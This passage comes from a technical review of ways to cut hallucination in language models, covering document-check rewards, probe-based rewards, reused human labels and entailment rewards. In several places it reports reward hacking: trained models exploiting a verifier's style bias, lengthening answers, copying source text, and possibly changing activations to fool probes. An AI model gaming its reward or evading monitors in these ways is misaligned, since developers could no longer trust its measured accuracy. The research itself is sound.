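$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down. If two of the eight answers pass, each gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the reward. As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

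Splitting answers into claims would slow this down. VeriScore, an automatic scorer similar to FActScore, extracts the claims and then verifies each one separately. In Chen and colleagues' setup, it retrieves four passages of 256 tokens per claim, so the verifier reads about 31,000 tokens of documents for an answer with 30 claims. The single check reads eight passages of 512 tokens, or about 4,100 tokens, and requires no extraction step. Measured throughput was two to four times as high with the single check, depending on answer length.

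RLAIF-V found the opposite for images, where judging one claim at a time worked far better than scoring whole answers. The two results may be compatible, because the whole-answer judge in RLAIF-V had to give an overall score, while the verifier used by Chen and colleagues only has to find one conflict with a text it is given. When they had the same verifier rate each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, the trained model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

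### Binary and continuous rewards compared

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in five ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they used VeriScore to choose the best answer, and for DPO, they used it to choose the pair of answers with the largest gap in accuracy. The other three used reinforcement learning, each with one of these rewards: an AI judge's rating of overall quality, a continuous VeriScore reward, or the binary reward.

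| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| AI judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Continuous VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
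| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

DPO and the continuous reward both rely on VeriScore, so the gap between 53.4% and 40.6% is good evidence for scoring answers during training instead of collecting preference pairs once. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate.

The binary reward's advantage in long answers is smaller than the headline 39% fall in hallucination suggests. It beat the continuous reward by six points on biographies but by only 0.3 on a benchmark of other real-world subjects. The two differed more clearly in their side effects on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. The continuous reward lowered the model's score by 12.5 points, and the binary reward lowered it by less than one. To limit the damage, the researchers had to stop the continuous run after about 1,000 steps, half the usual number, so it had less time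 to reduce hallucination. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward led by nine points on long answers and lowered the general average from 58.7 to 58.2.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% before. These figures imply correct answers fell only from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess, it scored 20.6%, slightly above its original 20.2%, so the training had not erased its knowledge.

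The reward alone does not encourage the model to answer. "I don't know" contradicts no document and always earns 1, while an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering, so $\beta$ controls how cautious it becomes. In one comparison, $\beta=0.001$ led to very short, uninformative answers, and $\beta=0.003$ prevented this.

### Claims that no document covers

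Checkers differ in how they treat a claim that the retrieved text neither supports nor contradicts. FactTune and FactAlign count it as an error, while Chen and colleagues instruct their verifier to accept it. If Varga's encyclopedia entry mentioned Lisbon but gave no year, FactTune would penalize a biography with the correct year, 1956, as much as one with 1950, and the model would learn to leave out the year. Chen and colleagues' binary reward would accept both biographies, so the model would learn nothing about the year.

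Counting missing evidence as error produces many wrong labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts against the evidence. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. Preference labels built from such verdicts would often penalize an answer for a claim that the evidence supports.

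The choice of documents matters just as much. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. By their averages, nearly 30% of the claims without support in Wikipedia had support elsewhere on the web, compared with a tenth in Min and colleagues' small manual check. Poor retrieval may explain part of the difference, because the automatic check searched the articles in 25-word windows and could miss evidence spread over a paragraph.

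The binary reward's rule has the opposite weakness, since an invented detail passes if no saved page mentions the subject. Chen and colleagues found the pages by searching with another model's answer. If the model in training writes about something missing from that answer, the pages are less likely to expose a mistake. This may encourage the model to invent obscure details rather than familiar ones, although the lower rate of false claims on biographies suggests that this effect did not dominate.

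Researchers mostly avoid poorly documented subjects in training. Tian and colleagues chose people and conditions with Wikipedia pages, and Chen and colleagues dropped prompts with too few web pages. The training data are therefore thinnest where hallucinations are most common. Some of the benefit carries over to new topics. Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B on half of their 38 topics. Compared with training on general preferences alone, adding the factuality data raised its score by 7.0 points on those topics and 4.0 points on the other half.

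Documents can also be wrong or out of date. Huang and Chen used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which contains no support for a true claim about 2023. Web pages are more current but less reliable, and a keyword search does not separate careful sources from careless ones. With an all-or-nothing reward, one mistaken page can eliminate the entire reward for a correct answer, while with a continuous score the answer loses credit for only one claim. For medicine or law, someone would have to choose the sources, which brings back some of the expert work that automatic checking was supposed to remove.

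### Answers that leave things out

A reward for avoiding unsupported claims gives no credit for including useful ones. Chen and colleagues' figures for biographies are still encouraging, because almost all the claims the model cut were errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

A stricter version of the reward did more harm. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer a reward of 1 only if every factual sentence had support, so missing evidence counted as failure. To measure informativeness, they had two AI models list the points a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merge the lists into a checklist. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers with full support rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but its checklist coverage fell from 45.9% to 33.4% and its win rate in creative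 writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more than half its coverage. In early runs with that model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

Demanding full support also makes the reward rare when answers are long. If an answer makes 12 claims, each independently right 70% of the time, the whole answer is right 1.4% of the time. All eight attempts at a prompt would then fail about 90% of the time, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. On biographies written from memory, fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's answers had full support after training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge about the people, which this kind of training cannot supply.

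They got a better balance by adding the checklist to the reward:

$$r=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,W$$

$G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the coverage score, from 0 to 1, and $W$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn up to half the reward. Qwen3-4B's coverage rose to 49.9% and its creative writing improved. But only 27.3% of its answers had full support, a gain of six points over the original model instead of 20. With coverage as the only reward, the share with full support fell to 9.7%, so checklists can't replace the documents.

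### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the gains. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained models with the binary and the continuous reward and scored them on five benchmarks with a measure like $F_1@K$. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.8 with the binary reward and 65.2 with the continuous one. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either. The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' biographies, since a model that makes half as many claims but keeps the correct ones should score much higher on this measure. The two groups trained and tested under different conditions, which may explain the discrepancy, but the binary reward clearly does not always have an advantage.

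Luo and colleagues did better by using document checks to edit the training text. They used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning against search results and mark it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removed or softened anything in the final answer that came from unreliable steps, and the model was trained to imitate both the marks and the edited answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 71.8. The trained model can make a false step in its reasoning without repeating it in the answer.

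Amatya and colleagues compared five factuality methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They included FactAlign and a reward based on VeriScore, but not FactTune or the binary reward. None of the five clearly improved on the original model. Web searches supported 35.1% of the claims in the original model's biographies, compared with 34.3% after training with FactAlign and 34.2% after training with the VeriScore reward.

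These are weak grounds for concluding that document checking doesn't work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small budgets, and the VeriScore run had about a tenth of the published number of steps. When they tested the Llama-3 8B model that Huang and Chen had released, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the original. When they retrained Gemma-2B themselves, its score fell, but they had left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had already found that FactAlign fails without it.

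## The case for training a small model to imitate an expensive labeller

An AI judge is cheap without web search, but searching before each verdict can raise the cost to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate that 300 steps of reinforcement learning would cost $344,064 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses small classifiers trained to imitate that judge, and they spent $3,818 on rewards for the same number of steps.

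Researchers who favour imitation would pay for expensive labels once, train a cheap labeller on them, and use it for the millions of judgements that follow. Xiao and colleagues did this for images by training their hallucination detector on labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V.

### What the searching judge would cost

In RLFR, the model in training tries to correct its own false statements. Each training step needs grades for 32,768 of these attempts, and Google charged $35 per 1,000 searches at the time:

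$$32{,}768\times 300\times\frac{\$35}{1{,}000}=\$344{,}064$$

The estimate assumes one search per attempt and leaves out the charge for the text that Gemini reads and writes, as well as the cost of finding the false statements. However, a more accurate judge might have needed fewer steps. RLFR's own figure is based on 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, and is about a ninetieth of the estimate.

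Searches have since become cheaper. Google lists a price of $14 per 1,000 searches for its Gemini 3 models, after a free monthly allowance. At that price, the judge's bill would fall to about $138,000, or 36 times RLFR's.

The $3,818 also excludes the cost of the labels that the classifiers learned from. Gemini checked about 5 million details twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 attempted corrections and retractions. If each request used one search, the search fees at the old price would be about $58,000. Imitation would then be five or six times cheaper than the searching judge for a single training run, and the advantage would grow if later runs could reuse the classifiers.

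Human labellers would cost even more. Each step's 32,768 attempts concern only 512 answers, so 300 steps use 153,600 answers. At the $4 that Min and colleagues paid per biography, checking them would cost $614,400. But these answers contain about 64 checkable details each, nearly twice as many as the biographies. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives another price for human checking: $2 for a paragraph of 21 facts, or about 10 cents per fact, close to the 12 cents that Min and colleagues paid. At those rates, checking the answers would cost $0.9 million to $1.2 million. Grading the 9.8 million attempts one at a time would cost about the same again, though people could save some work because each detail has 32 attempts.

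### An annotator that labels its own training data

*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check sentences against a reference document. The model first decides whether a sentence states any fact. It then picks out the relevant parts of the document and marks the sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

Gu and colleagues started with 12,188 sentences from 2,798 answers on 800 topics. GPT-4 drafted the labels and people corrected them. The researchers trained a first annotator on these sentences, then enlarged the dataset twice without more human labels. In the second stage, 13 more open models answered the same questions and the first annotator labelled their answers. In the third, the researchers added new topics and questions, and a second annotator labelled the answers.

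| Labeller | Sentences in training data | Accuracy on held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 87.0% |
| First annotator | 12,188 | 84.8% |
| Second annotator | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| Third annotator | 822,520 | 89.6% |

At 10 cents a sentence, human labelling would cost about $82,000 for the full dataset and $1,200 for the part the method starts from.

A model can improve by training on its own labels because some of its mistakes are random. The annotator labels every sentence several times and keeps the most common label, so the next annotator learns from labels with fewer errors than a single attempt would give. Without this voting, the third annotator reached only 86.7%. It reached 86.4% when the first annotator labelled all the new data, so improving the annotator between rounds mattered as well as the amount of data.

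GPT-4 has an advantage in this comparison because it also drafted the test labels, and the people who corrected them tended to leave its drafts alone. The annotator still beat it, but the lead is small. It would be 17 sentences if the test set has 660 sentences, which fits the percentages. Any GPT-4 mistakes that people overlooked could be in both the training and the test labels.

The annotator scored 81.5% on HaluEval and 94.4% on HalluQA, two datasets built by other groups, while GPT-4 scored 65.1% and 62.8%. The first annotator had already reached 79.9% and 91.7%, so the extra 810,000 sentences added little, and most of the lead over GPT-4 came from the human-corrected labels and the step-by-step format.

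Gu and colleagues used the annotator to choose among answers instead of training on its labels. InternLM2-7B wrote 36 answers to each question, and they kept the one in which the annotator found the smallest share of hallucinated sentences. An automatic measure of agreement with reference text rose from 25% to 37%. The annotator imitates the reading part of a fact-checker's job but not the search, so someone still has to supply the right document.

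### Finding invented details in a model's activations

A labeller can be far smaller if it uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Once trained, it needs no documents, and it can run while the model generates text.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to find invented or misused entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities over atomic claims because splitting an answer into claims rewords it, so the labels no longer line up with the original tokens.

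They first had several open models write long answers to more than 20,000 prompts about science, law, medicine, history and famous people, with instructions to give as many specifics as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations. They then trained a probe to predict the labels:

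$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the activations at token $i$ in one of the model's last layers, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. Training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers.

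Claude's labels are decent but noisy. A person who searched the web independently agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if a quarter of the entities in an answer are false, Claude would flag about 20 false ones and 12 true ones out of every 100, so more than a third of the entities labelled as hallucinations in the training data would be correct.

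The probes still learned a useful signal. The researchers measured it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. For long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

| Method | AUC | Hallucinated entities found when 10% of supported ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 30% |
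| Disagreement between resampled continuations | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |

Asking the models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations worked much worse in long answers, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning them for that task barely helped. The LoRA probe also reached 0.91 on medical questions from a dataset it had not trained on. But all these tests of long text treated Claude's labels as correct, so the scores measure how well a probe imitates Claude rather than how often the probe is right.

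Developers may not have to buy such labels for every new model. A probe trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when tested on another's. Labels for short trivia answers are much cheaper to make, but on long answers, probes trained on them scored about 0.10 lower in AUC than probes trained on long answers, however many short examples the researchers added.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. In one test, they stopped the model and had it say "I don't know" whenever a probe's score was too high. Reducing wrong answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

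### Using probes as rewards

A probe that is too unreliable to block answers may still be good enough to train on, since training averages over millions of its scores. Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and they tested this on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. They used the prompts from Obeso's group, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive labeller. Gemini searched the web for each entity in two separate passes, and a label counted only if both passes agreed. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw false statements. The researchers trained four probes on the results, and used them as follows:

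1. The model in training writes several long answers to a prompt.
2. A localization probe marks out the entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the one before it.
3. A classification probe estimates the probability that each entity is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
4. For a sample of the flagged entities, the model makes 32 separate attempts to respond. In each, it can maintain the statement, retract it or correct it.
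5. A correction probe scores the corrections and a retraction probe scores the retractions. Maintaining the statement earns nothing.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that score above the average for their entity more likely.

Retractions need a separate probe because a good retraction only has to identify the doubtful detail, while a good correction also has to replace it with a true one. Gemini approved 69% of Gemma's original retractions but only 15% of its corrections. To keep the model from always choosing to retract, the researchers multiply retraction scores by 0.65 and adjust them during training, aiming for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

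Suppose the model writes that Elna Varga moved to Lisbon in 1950. If the correction probe scores "she actually moved in 1956" at 0.8, the reward is 0.8. If the retraction probe scores "I'm not certain of the year she moved" at 0.9, the reward before any further adjustment is about 0.59.

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. If they read the model being trained, it could raise its reward without changing what it writes, by changing its activations so that the probes scored a false statement as true. With a frozen copy, only the text can change the score. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post on the project, gives this as the reason the model learned to write better corrections instead of evading the probes. The model could still learn wording that the probes overrate, as with any reward model. When the researchers later ran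 the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes picked out good corrections as well as before, so a developer doesn't need to keep the frozen copy after training.

Probes on Gemma's activations were a better source of rewards than Gemma's written grades. When the researchers generated 256 responses to each flagged entity and used the probes to choose one, the share of successful responses was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used the written grades. In an earlier version of the project, they trained the model on such grades, and it hallucinated more.

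### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, but most of it depends on the probes running while the model answers. When they flag an entity, the model writes 32 possible responses and the probes help choose one. The program adds that response to the answer, and the model continues from there. The averages from three runs show how much each part contributes:

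| Set-up | False entities per answer | Fall from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions added as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting errors that the model then corrects or retracts | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model alone, so that is the figure to compare with methods such as FactTune, whose models answer without help. The trained model still averaged about 63 entities per answer, so this gain did not come from saying less. Another 35 points come from how the added text affects what the model writes next. After a correction, the model has less false material to build on and may write more cautiously. The last 13 points are errors that stay in the answer but are followed by a correction or retraction. Retractions are more common than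 corrections, so a reader often sees a false statement followed by advice to check it.

Much of the reduction in errors requires no reinforcement learning. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer errors when the researchers added its own untrained corrections and retractions in the same way. Reinforcement learning raised the reduction to 58%, mainly by improving the responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same correction and retraction data reduced errors by only 39% in a single run, and the model by itself did not improve.

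The trained model also learned to correct or retract almost any statement a probe flagged, even if it was true. The probes wrongly flagged about one true statement per answer. The original Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of these, but the trained model maintained almost none, which was predictable because training gave no reward for maintaining a statement. The 58% figure already accounts for this harm, but the problem was more serious in about 3% of answers. When asked about the real Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote partway through its answer that it didn't know of any such case, then kept retracting its own statements about it.

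Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, using the same instructions and search tools, so the 58% reduction measures only errors that Gemini finds. As with FactTune, some of the gain may come from learning the scorer's quirks. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project but did not publish how often they agreed with Gemini. Tian and colleagues, by comparison, also had people count the errors after training.

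### Errors that a probe cannot see

A small model can outperform the labeller it imitates where the labeller's mistakes are random, as happened with voting in *ANAH-v2*, but it reproduces consistent mistakes. Better labels might not help much at present. When Obeso and colleagues tested their probes against labels from the stronger Claude Opus 4, AUC rose by only about 0.01.

The more serious limit is that activations may not contain information about whether a statement is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reveal whether a model is recalling something it has learned. When a model knows nothing about a person and guesses a birthplace, its activations look different from those behind a remembered fact. But a model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago may state that he was born there, using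 the same learned association that lets it answer correctly that he worked in the city, so its activations may not distinguish the error from the correct answer.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers prevented the model from using the subject's name when it chose the next word. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. The best probe they trained on Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 0.93 for telling unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability the model gave its answer had an AUC of 0.49 for associated errors, which is no better than chance.

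Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, so they may be more common in everyday use than in tests with many obscure names. They also limit what refusal training can achieve. After the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of questions on which it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it could not tell these two groups apart.

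Cheang and colleagues used short prompts and only a few thousand training examples. Probes trained on millions of labels from long answers may do better, but neither Obeso's nor Prasad's group reports results for associated errors separately. In Prasad and colleagues' evaluation, the probes missed 44% of the false entities that Gemini found, and those misses could include many associated errors.

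Other tests of methods that read activations have had mixed results. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several and found that only two, DRIFT and SAPLMA, were consistently better than guessing on two benchmarks. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million parameters. Obeso's group found the reverse in long answers, and *PARALLAX* found token probabilities almost useless. The ranking evidently depends on the model and the kind of text, so a developer can't assume that a probe from one study will work on another task.

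Prasad and colleagues suggest using the expensive judge only when a probe's output is uncertain. This would work well for guesses about obscure people, where a probe can detect that the model is not recalling anything. It would miss many associated errors, because their activations resemble those of correct answers and the probe may classify them as correct with high confidence. To find those errors, a developer would also have to pay for searches on a random sample of the statements that the probe classifies as correct.

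## The case for reusing data that people have already labelled

All the approaches so far involve buying new labels, whether from people, an AI judge or a model with web search. Some researchers think much of the necessary human judgement already exists. For more than a decade, people have been paid to caption photographs, answer questions about them, decide whether one sentence follows from another and choose between two answers. Developers can use these data as training examples, evidence for a reward model, the basis of an automatic reward or preference pairs whose labels need correcting. The data are free or nearly free, but few of the people who made them were looking for false statements in a model's answers.

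### Human answers as training examples

LLaVA was trained on conversations about images that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images. GPT-4 had only captions and object positions, so it sometimes invented details, and LLaVA learned those too. To counter this, Sun and colleagues mixed 98,000 of the conversations with 122,000 examples based on human labels: 83,000 yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. They combined the questions into conversations with several rounds.

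The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's score rose from 38.7 to 52.1 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, and from 76.0 to 82.7 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image. Adding VQA-v2 alone raised the POPE score to 82.0, perhaps because both use yes-or-no questions. On 96 open-ended questions, GPT-4 found a hallucination in 67% of the new model's answers, compared with 76% of the original LLaVA's.

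A model trained on old datasets can also learn their format. On LLaVA-Bench, adding only one of the three sets cut the score from 81.0 to between 30.4 and 46.6, probably because the model learned to answer too briefly. Adding all three raised the score to 86.3, but the paper doesn't explain why the combination avoided the problem.

Labels can also become false if a developer changes the image. Many training programs crop images at random for variety, which may remove an object that the caption mentions. Yu and colleagues left cropping out when they trained RLHF-V. With cropping, the share of answers containing a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, or six more answers out of 146. However, the share with a false object fell from 21.9% to 18.5%, so this is weak evidence that cropping does harm.

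### Captions as evidence for the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a model similar to the one it will score, so the two tend to make mistakes on the same images. Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. To address this, they used Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), which gives the reward model text that people have already written about the image. In an invented example, a photograph shows a man alone on a park bench, with a bicycle against a tree behind him.

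| Input to the reward model, in order | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | The photograph |
| Factual information | "A man sitting alone on a bench feeding pigeons." "An older man throws bread to some birds." "Pigeons gather around a man's feet." "A person in a hat feeds birds in a park." "A man on a wooden bench with pigeons." |
| Request | Describe the photograph. |
| Answer to score | "A man and a woman sit on a bench feeding pigeons. A bicycle leans against a tree." |

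The first caption describes a man sitting alone, so the woman beside him is the false object. The bicycle is real, but none of the captions mentions it. The reward model has to detect it in the image, and may instead learn to penalize anything the captions leave out.

The five captions come from COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. For questions from A-OKVQA, the reward model also gets three rationales, which are short explanations that people wrote for the correct answer. The reward model learns to use this text from the same 10,000 human comparisons that Sun and colleagues bought for $3,000, and it gets the text again whenever it scores an answer. The language model in training receives only the image and the request, so it can't raise its score by copying the captions.

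Two simple rules adjust the score. If $I$ is the image, $f$ the factual information, $x$ the request and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens, the reward before the usual KL penalty is

$$r=r_\phi(I,f,x,y)+c\,\frac{n}{896}+b$$

The maximum length is 896 tokens. The constant $c$ is −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions, because longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations. A detailed description of 224 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, therefore loses 10 points. For complex reasoning $c$ is +2.5, so longer answers earn slightly more. Where the old dataset records the right option, $b$ is 2 for choosing it and 0 for choosing a wrong one. An answer that breaks off loses a further 8 points.

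The researchers compared this with ordinary RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter model. MMHal-Bench is the set of 96 open-ended questions, scored from 0 to 6.

| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the three human datasets | – | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus ordinary RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
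| The same, plus ordinary RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus Fact-RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, even with the larger reward model. Sun and colleagues think the language model had learned to get higher rewards by writing longer answers. Fact-RLHF raised the score to 2.1 but lost about a point on POPE. Because Fact-RLHF adds both the captions and the rules, which include a penalty that directly discourages long answers, we can't tell how much the captions contributed.

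The augmented reward model was less useful for filtering existing data. When the researchers used it to discard between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's conversations before fine-tuning, scores on MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench hardly changed.

### What a higher MMHal-Bench score means

MMHal-Bench covers eight kinds of question, such as counting, colour and position, for each of 12 kinds of object. Sun and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard by keeping questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. They wrote new questions about images from another collection, OpenImages, so that no model would have seen them in training.

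A score of 3 or more means an answer contains no hallucination, and more informative answers score higher. A model can therefore raise its average without hallucinating less, and this appears to be what happened. GPT-4 found a hallucination in 67% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers before Fact-RLHF and 68% after. For the larger model, the rates were 55% and 57%. Fact-RLHF made the answers more informative, but on this test the fall in hallucination came entirely from the earlier fine-tuning on human datasets.

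GPT-4's counts are uncertain. The version available at the time couldn't accept images through the public interface, so it judged each answer from the names of a few objects and one human-written reference answer. It was told to be cautious because the reference might leave out objects. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people on 94% of answers from two models. But Yu and colleagues used the benchmark and found the annotations too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they kept its ratings of informativeness and paid people to look for hallucinations.

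The choice of judge changed the result considerably. Human judges found hallucinations in 70.8% of LLaVA's answers and 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's, a gap of about five points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF was 19 points better than the smaller original LLaVA and 27 points better than the larger one. The two evaluations may have used different versions of the models, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

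### Entailment data as a reward

Researchers have long paid people to judge entailment, meaning whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). With a news article as the premise and its summary as the hypothesis, a classifier trained on those judgements can detect unsupported claims in the summary without new labels. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used entailment as a reward, alternating it with a reward for covering the important points.

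Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an existing classifier trained on ANLI, a public entailment dataset. For article $x$ and summary $y$, their reward is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a summary to which the classifier assigns a 90% probability of entailment gets −0.09 from the first term, and one with a 10% probability gets −2.07.

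XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put details in the opening that they don't repeat, so a well-written opening can be a poor example of a faithful summary. Human raters found only 23.6% of these sentences fully supported by the rest of the article. A model trained to imitate them did about as badly, at 27.3%.

Using the classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the training data raised the share of fully supported outputs only to 31.3%. Using it as the reward, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, raised the share to 56.6%, and raters also found these summaries more concise and better at capturing the main point. Each figure comes from 100 articles with three raters apiece, so the gain from filtering could be chance, but the gain from the reward is too large to be chance.

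Entailment labels may work better than preferences collected for the task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the entailment-trained model scored 77.6 on an independent measure of consistency, while an earlier model trained on human preferences scored 74.2. However, the annotators who provided those preferences judged overall quality, and the entailment-trained model's summaries averaged 27 words, compared with 37 for the earlier model, so they had fewer claims to support.

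The reward encouraged brevity on XSum too. Of 60 summaries that changed enough during training to reverse the classifier's verdict, 27 dropped a detail and 13 replaced one with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The average length fell from about 22 words to 18 with the largest model, and by half with the smallest.

The classifier was also far more lenient than people. For the model that human raters scored at 56.6%, it accepted 94.7% of the summaries in the full test set. Most of the errors it missed were small additions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier may have relied on information it had already learned about him. Roit and colleagues point out that training cannot remove errors the classifier doesn't detect.

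Another weakness of entailment as a reward is that a model can earn it by copying, since any text entails itself. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from retrieved passages and were rewarded for the share of sentences that a small checking model classified as supported. With this reward, the share of words that Qwen3.5-9B copied directly from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of expected facts in its answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

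In answers that people had labelled for an earlier dataset, Pham and colleagues found that 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. But a reader who wants an explanation gets little from a copied sentence. The researchers had more success when they rewarded only sentences that the model wrote itself and that added something to the question, and only when those sentences were supported. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the median error rate in such sentences fell by 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

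A developer can also use entailment scores to choose among a model's answers rather than to train the model. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) scores each sentence against the retrieved passage that best supports it, penalises contradictions heavily, and drops partial answers that score badly.

### Correcting old preference pairs

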